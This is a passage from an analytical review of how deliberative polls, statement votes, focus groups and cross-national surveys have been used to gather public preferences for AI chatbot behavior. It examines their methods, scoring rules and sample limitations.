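Participants did better on a five-question quiz that Chang and colleagues gave before and after the forum. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to produce false information) rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points in the other countries. Averaged across all five questions, Brazilians gained about 4 points, Americans and Spaniards 9, and Germans 11. Yet Brazil had the largest single shift in opinion, and its shifts were about as large overall as those in the other countries. Learning the kind of facts in the quiz therefore doesn't seem to have driven the changes in opinion, though four countries are too few to settle the matter. Someone can turn against the secret use of past conversations after hearing a good argument about consent, without learning anything about how chatbots work.

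Between the first survey and the second, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. Talking to a chatbot may have changed these new users' opinions, and they might have reached the same views without talking to anyone at the forum.

The briefing is harder to assess. The organizers had an advisory committee check it, gave arguments on both sides, and put experts with competing views on the panels. These standard safeguards of deliberative polling make crude bias less likely. But many of the experts came from the same committee, so any blind spot it had could have affected both the briefing and the panels. The proposals on past conversations also described their purpose as offering "the best user experience", which makes the practice sound attractive. Everyone received the same materials, so nobody can tell whether a different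 but equally fair briefing would have led them to different conclusions.

### The sponsor and the group

Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the four countries and helped to run the forum. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) concludes that people are open to generative AI chatbots but want transparency and control. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact did rise, by between 4 and 9 points, but Chang and colleagues don't compare participants with the controls on this question.

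However, the forum's clearest result was that people turned against the use of their conversations without their knowledge, and a sponsor that wants to personalize its products has no obvious reason to want that. Meta's influence on the agenda is a more serious concern than pressure on participants to give particular answers. Participants could rate only the proposals they were given, and a different organization might have asked, for example, whether companies should keep these conversations at all.

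The organizers have responded to some of these concerns. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta has promised to disclose more about how it uses the results and is supporting independent researchers who will analyze the data. Their work could resolve several of the statistical problems above, but it can't add proposals that participants didn't discuss.

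Social pressure in a group can also change people's answers without any new argument. Deliberative pollsters try to limit this by giving everyone a chance to speak, not requiring agreement, and collecting final opinions by survey. If pressure to conform had dominated, we would expect members of mixed groups to become more alike. In most countries, chatbot users and non-users did move slightly closer together. But Brazilian men and women moved apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike. Support rose from 59.9% to 62.7% among men and fell from 52.7% to 48.8% among women, which nearly doubled the gap. Young Germans also moved away from older ones on humanlike and offensive chatbots.

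These comparisons can't rule out influence within small groups, where one persuasive speaker might win over nine listeners. Researchers could test for this by checking whether members of the same group changed more similarly than members of different groups. Chang and colleagues report results only for whole countries and for categories such as age and education.

### Agents in 2024 and 2025

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only replying. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of about 1,000 people answered both surveys.

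Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research center that houses the lab, reports that participants discussed 19 proposals and preferred agents that let users actively choose whether to be remembered. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making this clear to the user. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's relationships if the other person knew. These results closely resemble those from 2023, although the countries and the technology were different. But the summary gives hardly any figures, so we can't tell whether participants arrived with these views or formed them during the discussion.

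In one reversal from 2023, fewer people agreed after the 2024 forum that AI will make people feel less lonely. Agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in all four countries in 2023, by up to 10.6 points in Spain. The difference could be due to the countries, the briefing, the year or the switch from chatbots to agents, and the design does not separate these.

Meta and Stanford also stressed different findings. Meta concluded that the public in these regions "supports a vision for personalized AI" and mentioned suitable guardrails, while the Stanford summary put transparency, consent and privacy first. Both readings are compatible with participants who like personalization on certain conditions, and a company that ignores those conditions will build a product they don't want.

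In November 2025, the lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta as partners, which should make the agenda less dependent on one company's interests, though all six have a stake in AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards such as requiring approval before the agent finalized an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, but wanted them to ask about a user's norms instead of guessing from location or language. Both accounts describe participants' views after the discussion, but neither gives ratings from before and after, so they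 don't show how far opinions moved.

### AI glasses, now and in ten years

Before-and-after figures do exist for a separate forum that month, which dealt with glasses that can film and interpret what the wearer sees. Its 319 American participants rated three ways of deciding when the glasses should record, first for the present and then for a future ten years away in which many people wear them (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

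| Average rating, 0–10 | Now: before | Now: after | In ten years: before | In ten years: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 3.12 | 2.35 | 3.04 | 2.43 |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 5.57 | 5.61 | 5.60 | 5.17 |
| The wearer controls processing and capture | 7.95 | 8.59 | 8.00 | 8.50 |

The time frame made little difference to the ratings, and deliberation moved the first and third options in the same directions under both time frames. Participants wanted wearers to stay in control even in a world where such glasses are common. In contrast, one condition moved the average reaction to informing users by several points. Participants seem to have cared much more about who decides and who is informed than about the time frame.

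Opinion on the middle option, glasses that ask for permission, was less settled. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% when the question was about the present and fell from 46.9% to 40.5% when it was about the future. Neither change in the average rating was significant, so this may well be chance, but a company planning to launch such glasses would get a different impression from each version of the question.

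Opposition to glasses that record on their own initiative grew by 18 points. Only 2 of these points came from a fall in support, while 9 came from a fall in "don't know" and blank answers, so many participants were probably forming their first opinion of the product. In another part of the survey, support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules on the glasses rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and the average rating rose by 1.30 points. The rise in the rating is larger than any effect in the 2023 forum, but the two figures aren't comparable. The lab had a control group in 2025 and shows that it resembled the participants beforehand, but doesn't report how the control group's ratings changed.

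A fifth of the participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, though more than 90% said that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. This doesn't show that the software steered anyone, and some people may have been thinking of its prompts to consider opposing arguments. But the same software ran every group, so any push in one direction would have moved the overall result instead of canceling out across groups.

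### Do the shifts last?

The second survey in each forum came after the discussions, and none of the published results include a third. The lab describes deliberation as a way to get opinions that offer companies "durable steers", but a single survey after the event can't measure durability. The preference shifts that Simon and colleagues tracked had faded within a week. Opinions formed over a weekend of argument may last longer, or they may fade once the experts and other participants are gone.

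The lab compares the American forums of 2023 and 2025 on one measure, the share of participants who think AI has a positive impact on their lives. That share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% at the 2023 forum. In 2025, a new sample started at 38.2% and ended at 47.2%. The comparison shows that a result from a deliberating sample can go out of date as public opinion changes, even if every participant in the original forum still holds the same view. It doesn't show that anyone's opinion had faded, because the two forums had different participants.

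The share rose in all ten national samples from forums with published figures on this measure, by between 1.1 points (South Africa) and 11.8 points (Turkey). Deliberation may well make people warmer toward AI, at least for a while. But the American figures suggest that public opinion can shift by more than that over two years. The American share before deliberation was 11.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, so even after rising 9 points during the 2025 deliberation, it was still below its starting level in 2023.

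A proper test would be fairly simple. The lab has contact details for past participants and plans to call them, including those from its 2022 forum, to explain what became of their input. It could also ask them and the controls to rate the 2023 proposals again. Brazilian participants gave lower ratings than the controls did to the use of past conversations without telling the user, and the gap grew from 0.7 points before the forum to about 1.8 points after it. If the gap were still that wide, that would be good evidence that participants had learned something or formed a lasting view. If it had shrunk back to 0.7 points, the reason would matter. Participants might have drifted back to their old opinion, or the controls might have come to share the new one after three more years of using chatbots.

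## Do surveys and deliberative exercises end up asking for the same AI behavior?

The main exercises so far have produced similar lists of broad qualities. People want chatbots to be honest, give balanced information, admit to being machines and avoid hateful content. They disagree more when they judge particular replies, especially about politics and sex. The organizers also contributed to the agreement by choosing what participants reacted to and how to combine the answers.

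### A constitution from 38,000 votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles in plain English. A language model picks which of two replies better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from many such choices. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried this with principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

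The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Pilot studies had drawn many junk answers, so they admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. This presumably improved the answers, but it also left out many of the people most likely to have no view.

Participants used Polis, a statement-voting website, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off topic, which left 275 statements. They also removed some clear preferences that this kind of training couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

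The researchers opened the vote with 21 seed statements of their own to show people what a suitable statement looked like. They had marked eight as potentially controversial, including one about protecting free speech even when the content is offensive. None of the eight appears in the final constitution in its original wording, though one principle discourages conspiracy theories. Nine of the other 13 appear there almost word for word.

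Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably didn't make a material difference, because there were so many other statements and mainly the first voters saw the seeds. But nine of the 75 final principles (12%) closely follow a seed. Participants might have written similar statements anyway, so we can't tell how different the constitution would have been with other seeds.

The researchers found that about half the concepts in the public constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped. A small part of this overlap was there from the start, because seven of the seed statements drew on Anthropic's constitution, and five of those are among the nine that survived. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" is identical in both documents. Compared with Anthropic's, the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It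 also had more principles about what a chatbot should do and fewer about what it should avoid.

### What the trained models did

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Correct answers on school math problems | 85.6% | 85.2% |
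| Helpfulness score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which come from people's choices between models. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on both measures in their summary, but the gap in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant. It is still small, since a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

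The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The result makes sense if the Americans who contributed to its constitution wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that shared their views.

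Some of the replies show that a popular statement can have unintended effects when it becomes a rule. When asked for a very scary story about death, only the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", but people who agreed with this were probably not thinking of a user who wants a scary story. The public model also claimed to be learning continuously, apparently because of a principle about learning from mistakes. This claim was misleading and conflicts with the constitution's many principles about honesty.

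Huang and colleagues gave every principle the same weight, so avoiding scary replies counted as much as being truthful. They chose these examples to show differences between the models and had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. We therefore can't tell from the examples how often such problems occur.

### How the scoring rule picks the winners

The researchers chose statements by their group-aware consensus. Polis found two opinion groups, and the score multiplies their rates of agreement:

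score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Each additional group adds another factor to the product. Polis also smooths the rates slightly, so a few votes can't push a rate to 0% or 100%.

Suppose group 1 has 800 members and group 2 has 200.

| Statement | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
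| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Z (nobody disagrees, but 40% pass) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The same answers rank X first on overall agreement but Y first on group-aware consensus. The group-aware score protects the smaller group from a majority four times its size, but it also gives that group's members more influence. One more person agreeing with X raises the score more than nine times as much in group 2 as in group 1. Z ranks last even though nobody opposes it, because passing has the same effect as disagreeing.

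Either rule can be reasonable. A company choosing a default that users can easily change might want the one that pleases the most people. If users can't change the setting, the company has more reason to avoid one that most members of a large minority reject.

The result also depends on how people are grouped. Polis groups people by how they vote, whereas *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a project on how chatbots should handle subjects such as suicide, grouped them by age, religion, political party and other characteristics. If 95% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with a statement, and the parties are the two groups, the statement scores 0.475, just below Y. If each group instead contained equal numbers from both parties, agreement would be 72.5% in each and the statement would score 0.53, above Y. Choosing whose answers to include can also change the result. For example, leaving out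 the less consistent raters reversed some verdicts about harm.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, which corresponds to 85% agreement in both groups. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the same method would have included statements with less support.

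The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements probably fell just above or below it. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average, or 70 per group if the groups voted equally often. With so few votes, a statement that 85% of each group truly supports could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82, so chance partly determined which statements made the list.

### Ranking replies against the Model Spec

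OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey behind the CoVal dataset, in which about 1,000 people ranked finished replies and explained their choices, instead of voting on abstract statements. To see how well these rankings fit its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies using the Spec. The participants didn't read the Spec themselves.

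People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If that figure comes from comparing pairs of replies, random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

People could agree with the ranker without agreeing with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. A model that has learned what people like could match their rankings fairly well even when applying a document they would reject. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec, or with an altered version. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original figure would be weak evidence that people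 agree with the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and made proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The two approaches could lead to different rules. In one conversation, only the researcher saw that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

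OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It accepted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected allowing more political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of large-scale targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. Participants had supported allowing both tailored political content and erotica. The changes to the Spec therefore reflect the company's judgment as well as the public's, and someone who read only the revised Spec would underestimate how much the two differed.

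OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants had judged each reply in isolation, without considering, for example, whether allowing erotica might put children at risk. Some might have changed their minds after hearing such arguments, and a deliberative poll could test this. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether they endorsed the final proposals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, so a later round could include both deliberation and a vote on the final proposals.

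### Rules from focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes eight focus groups held between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each person rated sample conversations for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes with a few others from the same community, and rated them again.

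In one sample, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot answers that after five years in the industry, the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to conclusions, and one said it would have been better to admit that it couldn't tell.

In STELA, two researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules. They kept rules that only one of them had identified, so a single participant's remark could be enough to produce one. On Polis, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups to become a principle. The STELA rules therefore show which concerns came up, not how widely they were shared, and a rule that would have failed on Polis does not necessarily conflict with the Polis result.

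The materials also differed. *CALMA* (2025) points out that STELA's participants responded to dialogues and themes the researchers had selected, whereas the public constitution came from votes on Polis. Bergman and colleagues deliberately chose borderline examples of harmful speech about the four communities, which probably explains some of the participants' concern with bias. When the researchers sorted the rules into categories, 21% of the entries concerned impartiality, compared with none in Anthropic's constitution. This category is broader than political neutrality because it includes favoring one ethnic group over another as well as taking sides.

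All four communities wanted the chatbot to give accurate information with sources, avoid harmful stereotypes and not offer personal opinions. They differed in emphasis; for example, consideration for the user made up 19% of the entries from the women's groups and none of those from the Latino groups. But each community had only 21 to 30 entries, so a single entry accounts for 3 to 5 percentage points.

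The public constitution from the Polis vote covers human rights and threats to humanity, neither of which came up in the focus groups. Its human rights principle is almost identical to a seed statement, one supplied to participants at the start of the vote, so they may not have raised the subject themselves. Participants did write their own statements about AI not controlling or eradicating humans. The focus groups had little reason to mention that danger because they were discussing offensive replies.

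### Interviews and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to find the values behind people's first answers. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions for ChatGPT, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they pay attention to when making similar choices, and summarized the result on a "values card".

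GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, has 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took a typical participant 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages. A value rises if people judge it wiser than another value that already ranks highly. Suppose 60 people think that giving the girl the facts is wiser than telling her what to do, and 20 think that helping her weigh the facts against her beliefs is wiser still. Giving the facts would win a vote count 60 to 20, but PageRank ranks helping her weigh them higher, because it was judged wiser than a value that had itself been judged wiser than another.

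In the real data, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as more participants' judgments came in, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. Women who had considered an abortion had expressed this value more often than any other, and Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that PageRank can bring out the views of people with relevant experience. One value in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that the rule for combining answers can change a ranking even when the participants are the same.

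The interview can also reduce apparent disagreement. One participant began by writing that the girl would be committing murder. After a series of questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which asked ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this only for Christians and repeatedly objected to encouraging other faiths, but the card in the published transcript omits that condition. A developer who read only the card would wrongly think the participant supported religious tolerance.

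### Four issues compared

The table compares the exercises, including the 2023 Meta–Stanford forum, on four issues where at least two of them can be compared. The moral graph covers only three situations, so it has no column.

| Issue | Huang and colleagues: Polis vote | Bergman and colleagues: focus groups | OpenAI: ranked replies | 2023 forum: deliberative poll | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
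| Political neutrality | Give balanced information that reflects all sides | Don't express personal opinions | Strong agreement with the Spec on objectivity, but support for tailored political content | Asked whose sources and perspectives to use | Agree on the chatbot's own stance; writing for a campaign is a different question |
| Disclosure of being an AI | Identify itself as an AI and don't deceive | Several rules on honesty in general | Strong agreement with the Spec on honesty in general | At most 5% thought disclosure unnecessary | The vote and the forum agree on disclosure, but not clearly on frequency |
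| Personalization | No general principle on tailoring replies | Don't assume a user's identity or preferences | Tailored political content only | Support if the user knows and consents | Focus groups and forum are compatible; the others asked too little |
| Offensive content | Avoid hateful, racist, sexist and scary replies | Avoid harmful stereotypes | Support for erotica for consenting adults | Support for inoffensive chatbots by default | Agree on hateful content; erotica is a different question |

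The wording of the disclosure principle could create a conflict that participants never intended. Some wrote that the AI should identify itself "immediately", which may mean only a single notice at the start. The researchers merged this with similar statements into "Choose the response that most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". Taken literally, this principle favors a reminder in every reply, which only 19% of Americans at the 2023 forum wanted after deliberating.

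On personalization, the focus groups' rule that AI should not make assumptions fits with the 2025 forum, where participants wanted AI agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. The similarity is more notable because the two exercises involved different participants, organizers and technology, though both relied on discussion.

The clearest conflict is over how an AI should handle contested subjects. The public constitution favors replies that reflect all sides, but participants in the moral graph study thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. These results may still be compatible, because the first is a general principle and the second comes from particular conversations. Someone could want all sides in a summary of tax policy and fewer lists in a conversation about abortion. But a developer who has to choose one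 default would choose differently depending on which result they followed.

People can, without contradiction, want an inoffensive default on erotica and want adults to be able to change it. A company would be wrong to read the forum's result as opposition to all erotica, or the OpenAI result as support for erotic replies to everyone.

### What broad agreement can mean

People may simply agree on much of what a chatbot should do. Agreement in the Polis vote was high even before the scoring rule removed any statements, since the median score corresponds to about 84% agreement in both groups. The median was 0.25 on a polarization index that runs from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (agreement and disagreement are equal). A statement with 80% agreement, 5% disagreement and 15% passes would get that score. Huang and colleagues, who calculated the index, argue that public participation could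 help AI development get past partisan divides.

The focus groups support this reading because they also emphasized impartiality and factual accuracy more than Anthropic's constitution does. OpenAI's participants agreed strongly with the Spec on honesty and objectivity when they ranked actual replies, so the agreement extends beyond abstract statements.

But a statement can win wide support because people interpret it differently. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". These could hardly help a model choose between two competent replies to the girl considering an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that looking for statements with broad support rewards this vagueness.

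Their list of examples is partly unfair. It presents "The AI should not give advice" as a value that participants in the Polis exercise shared, but Huang and colleagues report rejecting that statement because too few people agreed with it. The criticism still applies to many of the principles that Huang and colleagues kept.

Their values cards may have a similar problem. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and were about equally likely to choose either kind (38.2% and 38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations. We would also expect this result if some cards were vague enough to suit both a question about an unwanted pregnancy and one about a boy who won't do his homework. The software also picked cards that resembled each participant's own value, which would make the two kinds more alike.

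The selection of statements made the public constitution look more harmonious than the vote had been. Participants voted on one statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the two opinion groups disagreed about them, so the constitution takes no position on whether the individual or the collective matters more. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, which will still face them when users ask about vaccine mandates or gun laws.

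The evidence supports a set of aims common to surveys and deliberative exercises, including honesty, balance, disclosure and avoiding demeaning language. It is weaker on how to rank these aims when they conflict. A company could reasonably use them to reject a bad reply, but it would need to ask people more specific questions to choose between two decent ones.

### The missing comparison

None of these exercises randomly assigned comparable people to different formats and asked them the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference between, say, the Polis vote and OpenAI's survey comes from the format rather than the questions, the participants or the year. Huang and colleagues recommend checking results like theirs with several methods.

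Klingefjord and colleagues came closest to testing this. Alongside the interviews, they ran two Polis votes, each with 300 Americans from an equivalent sample. One repeated Anthropic's exercise. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and used 25 opening answers from the interviews as seed statements. Interview participants rated their process higher than Polis voters rated theirs on every relevant question, such as whether they trusted it.

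These ratings don't show whether the interviews and votes led to different recommendations for AI behavior. People might enjoy an interview more than a quick vote and still end up with the same values. The reports on both votes are public, so other researchers could compare the most popular statements about abortion with the winning values cards. The samples were separate but similar, and the question was the same.

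A proper experiment would use a fixed set of specific questions, such as whether a chatbot should write a campaign message aimed at one voter's fears. Researchers could randomly assign 4,000 people to four equal groups that answer by survey, vote on statements, rank replies or deliberate. With 1,000 answers in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between two formats. The researchers would have to survey everyone assigned to deliberate, which the organizers of the 2023 forum did not do. They would also need to repeat some questions within each format to measure how much people's answers vary even when the format stays the same.

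The researchers should then combine the answers from each format using several different rules. If the formats agreed under each rule but different rules gave different results, recruiting more people or holding longer discussions wouldn't settle the matter. The company would have to decide how much weight to give a minority that objects, and defend that decision.

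## How much do the results vary between countries and samples?

In the largest survey of preferences about chatbot replies, people in the same country often made different choices, but the averages for the five countries were similar. National differences are clearer on some other questions, such as whom a self-driving car should save. But translation and recruitment can make two countries' results differ even when people in both want the same thing.

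### What a gap between two countries can mean

Suppose 56% of a US sample and 63% of a Chinese sample say that a chatbot should remember past conversations. Americans and Chinese people may really want different things. The question may also mean something different in each language, for instance if the Chinese word for "remember" sounds less like keeping a record. Or the samples may differ in more than nationality.

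*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) shows how large such differences can be. It compares which ethical principles 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia want AI systems to follow. About 30% of the American sample was under 35, compared with 67% of the Chinese sample. If 70% of people under 35 and 50% of older people in both countries wanted a chatbot with a memory, samples with these ages would produce the 56% and 63% above, even though nationality made no difference to anyone's answer.

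Researchers try to correct for this by weighting each person's answer by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If half the adults in both countries were under 35, each young Chinese respondent would count as 0.74 of a person and each older one as 1.53, and the result would be 60% in both countries. But weighting by age assumes that the young people in the sample think like other young people. It doesn't correct for people who sign up for online surveys being keener on AI than those who don't.

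Surveys in different countries may also take place at different times. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyzes attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, 16 from 2024 and eight from 2025. Rerunning the main analysis on the 2024 samples alone reversed the sign of about 13% of the estimates. The reversals could be due to events after the 2024 surveys or to the removal of eight countries, and a single round of surveys isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

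### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

Researchers can test measurement invariance if they ask several questions about the same attitude. They assume that each answer follows a simple formula:

answer = a + b × attitude + random error

Here, a is the answer that someone with a neutral attitude gives, and b is how much the answer rises as the attitude becomes more favorable. If b is the same in every country (metric invariance), researchers can compare relationships across countries, such as whether people who like AI in general also support a particular use of it. To compare national averages, they also need a to be the same (scalar invariance). If a translation leads neutral people to answer 5.6 in one country and 5.0 in another, the averages will differ by 0.6 points even if attitudes are identical.

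*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports this test for questions on support for military AI in nine countries. The model fit the answers almost equally well when *b* had to be the same in every country. When *a* also had to be the same, a standard index of fit fell by 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 that researchers usually allow. Some of the differences between the nine national averages may therefore come from the questions rather than from people's attitudes.

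Few of the exercises on chatbot behavior could use this test, because they usually ask only one question per issue. The test also misses a bias that affects every question equally. If people in one country tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, all their answers rise together, and in the model they appear to have a more favorable attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also finding out directly how people interpret a criterion such as "helpful", which would reveal some misunderstandings that statistics can't.

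### Three clusters of countries

The best-known evidence of national differences comes from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues compared average choices in 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and grouped similar countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries.

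The preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and strongest in the Southern cluster. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. The preference for saving people who crossed the road legally was about equally strong in all three clusters. Respondents in different clusters mostly favored the same side of each comparison, but to different degrees.

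A map with three colors makes the clusters look more distinct than they are. Hierarchical clustering sorts countries into groups even if the differences between them are gradual, and the researchers decide how many groups to keep. The data also can't show how many people in each cluster wanted the car to ignore a feature such as age, because the website forced people to choose.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Links shared on social media tend to reach people who resemble those who shared them. In countries where few people are online, visitors may be less typical of the population than visitors elsewhere. The results are therefore good evidence that visitors' preferences differed by country, but weaker evidence about how the countries' populations differ.

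### The same replies in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked people about chatbots directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked the best of four replies.

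One of the four replies was the default from Llama, Meta's language model. The researchers chose the other three to express different values. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Two of the chosen replies represented the ends of a dimension and the third represented the middle. On the first dimension, a person scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. The person's position was the average of these scores.

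In every country, positions centered on the balanced replies but spread widely to both sides, and the five distributions looked very similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may be due to the requests. The surveys behind the two dimensions cover God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ, whereas the requests involved tasks such as choosing a present for a niece, which most people can do without consulting their religion.

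People within each country probably differ less than they appear to. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if evenly split. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so the typical American's position on a dimension came from about three choices. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining replies, 37% would still average one-third or lower and look traditional, and 37% would average two-thirds or higher and look secular-rational. National averages don't have this problem, because random choices cancel out across 3,000 people. Comparing each person's position on half of the requests with their position on the other half would show how much of the spread is real.

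Leaving out the default reply also removed the clearest difference between the countries.

| | United States | Italy | France | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that went to the default reply | 61% | 53% | 51% | 45% | 35% |

Random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the default, because it usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave one side two of the four options. But people who share those values were probably more likely to choose it. Excluding it removed far more American choices than Indian ones, which could make the two countries look more alike.

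The 26-point gap between the United States and India is hard to interpret for the same reasons as any other national gap. Americans may prefer what the default says, or may just like its style. The replies were originally in English, and people in the other countries mostly read translations. Half of the Indian participants chose to read them in English and half in Hindi. Comparing these two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of language, because Indians who choose English probably differ in education and income from those who choose Hindi. Randomly assigning bilingual participants to a language would isolate that effect.

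The replies people can choose from also limit what researchers can learn about countries. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that a set of four ordinary replies from one model included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. A company that asked Brazilians and Italians to choose among such replies might conclude that they want the same thing, even if they would have chosen differently from a wider range of replies.

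### How the choice of raters changes the winner

In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, participants could talk to the models about whatever they liked. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched the census, and ran smaller studies in other countries, with quotas to balance world regions. They ranked the 21 models by how often participants rated each one above the others.

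The ranking of models changed with the participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts could be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were so close that their order depended heavily on who was drawn.

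People in different regions also raised different subjects, and models did better on some subjects than others. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those on open topics, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A model could therefore rank lower in one region because of what people there discussed, even if everyone would have judged the same reply the same way.

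Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, gave each group its highest-rated model, and checked how well that model suited the wider sample. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people disliked. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

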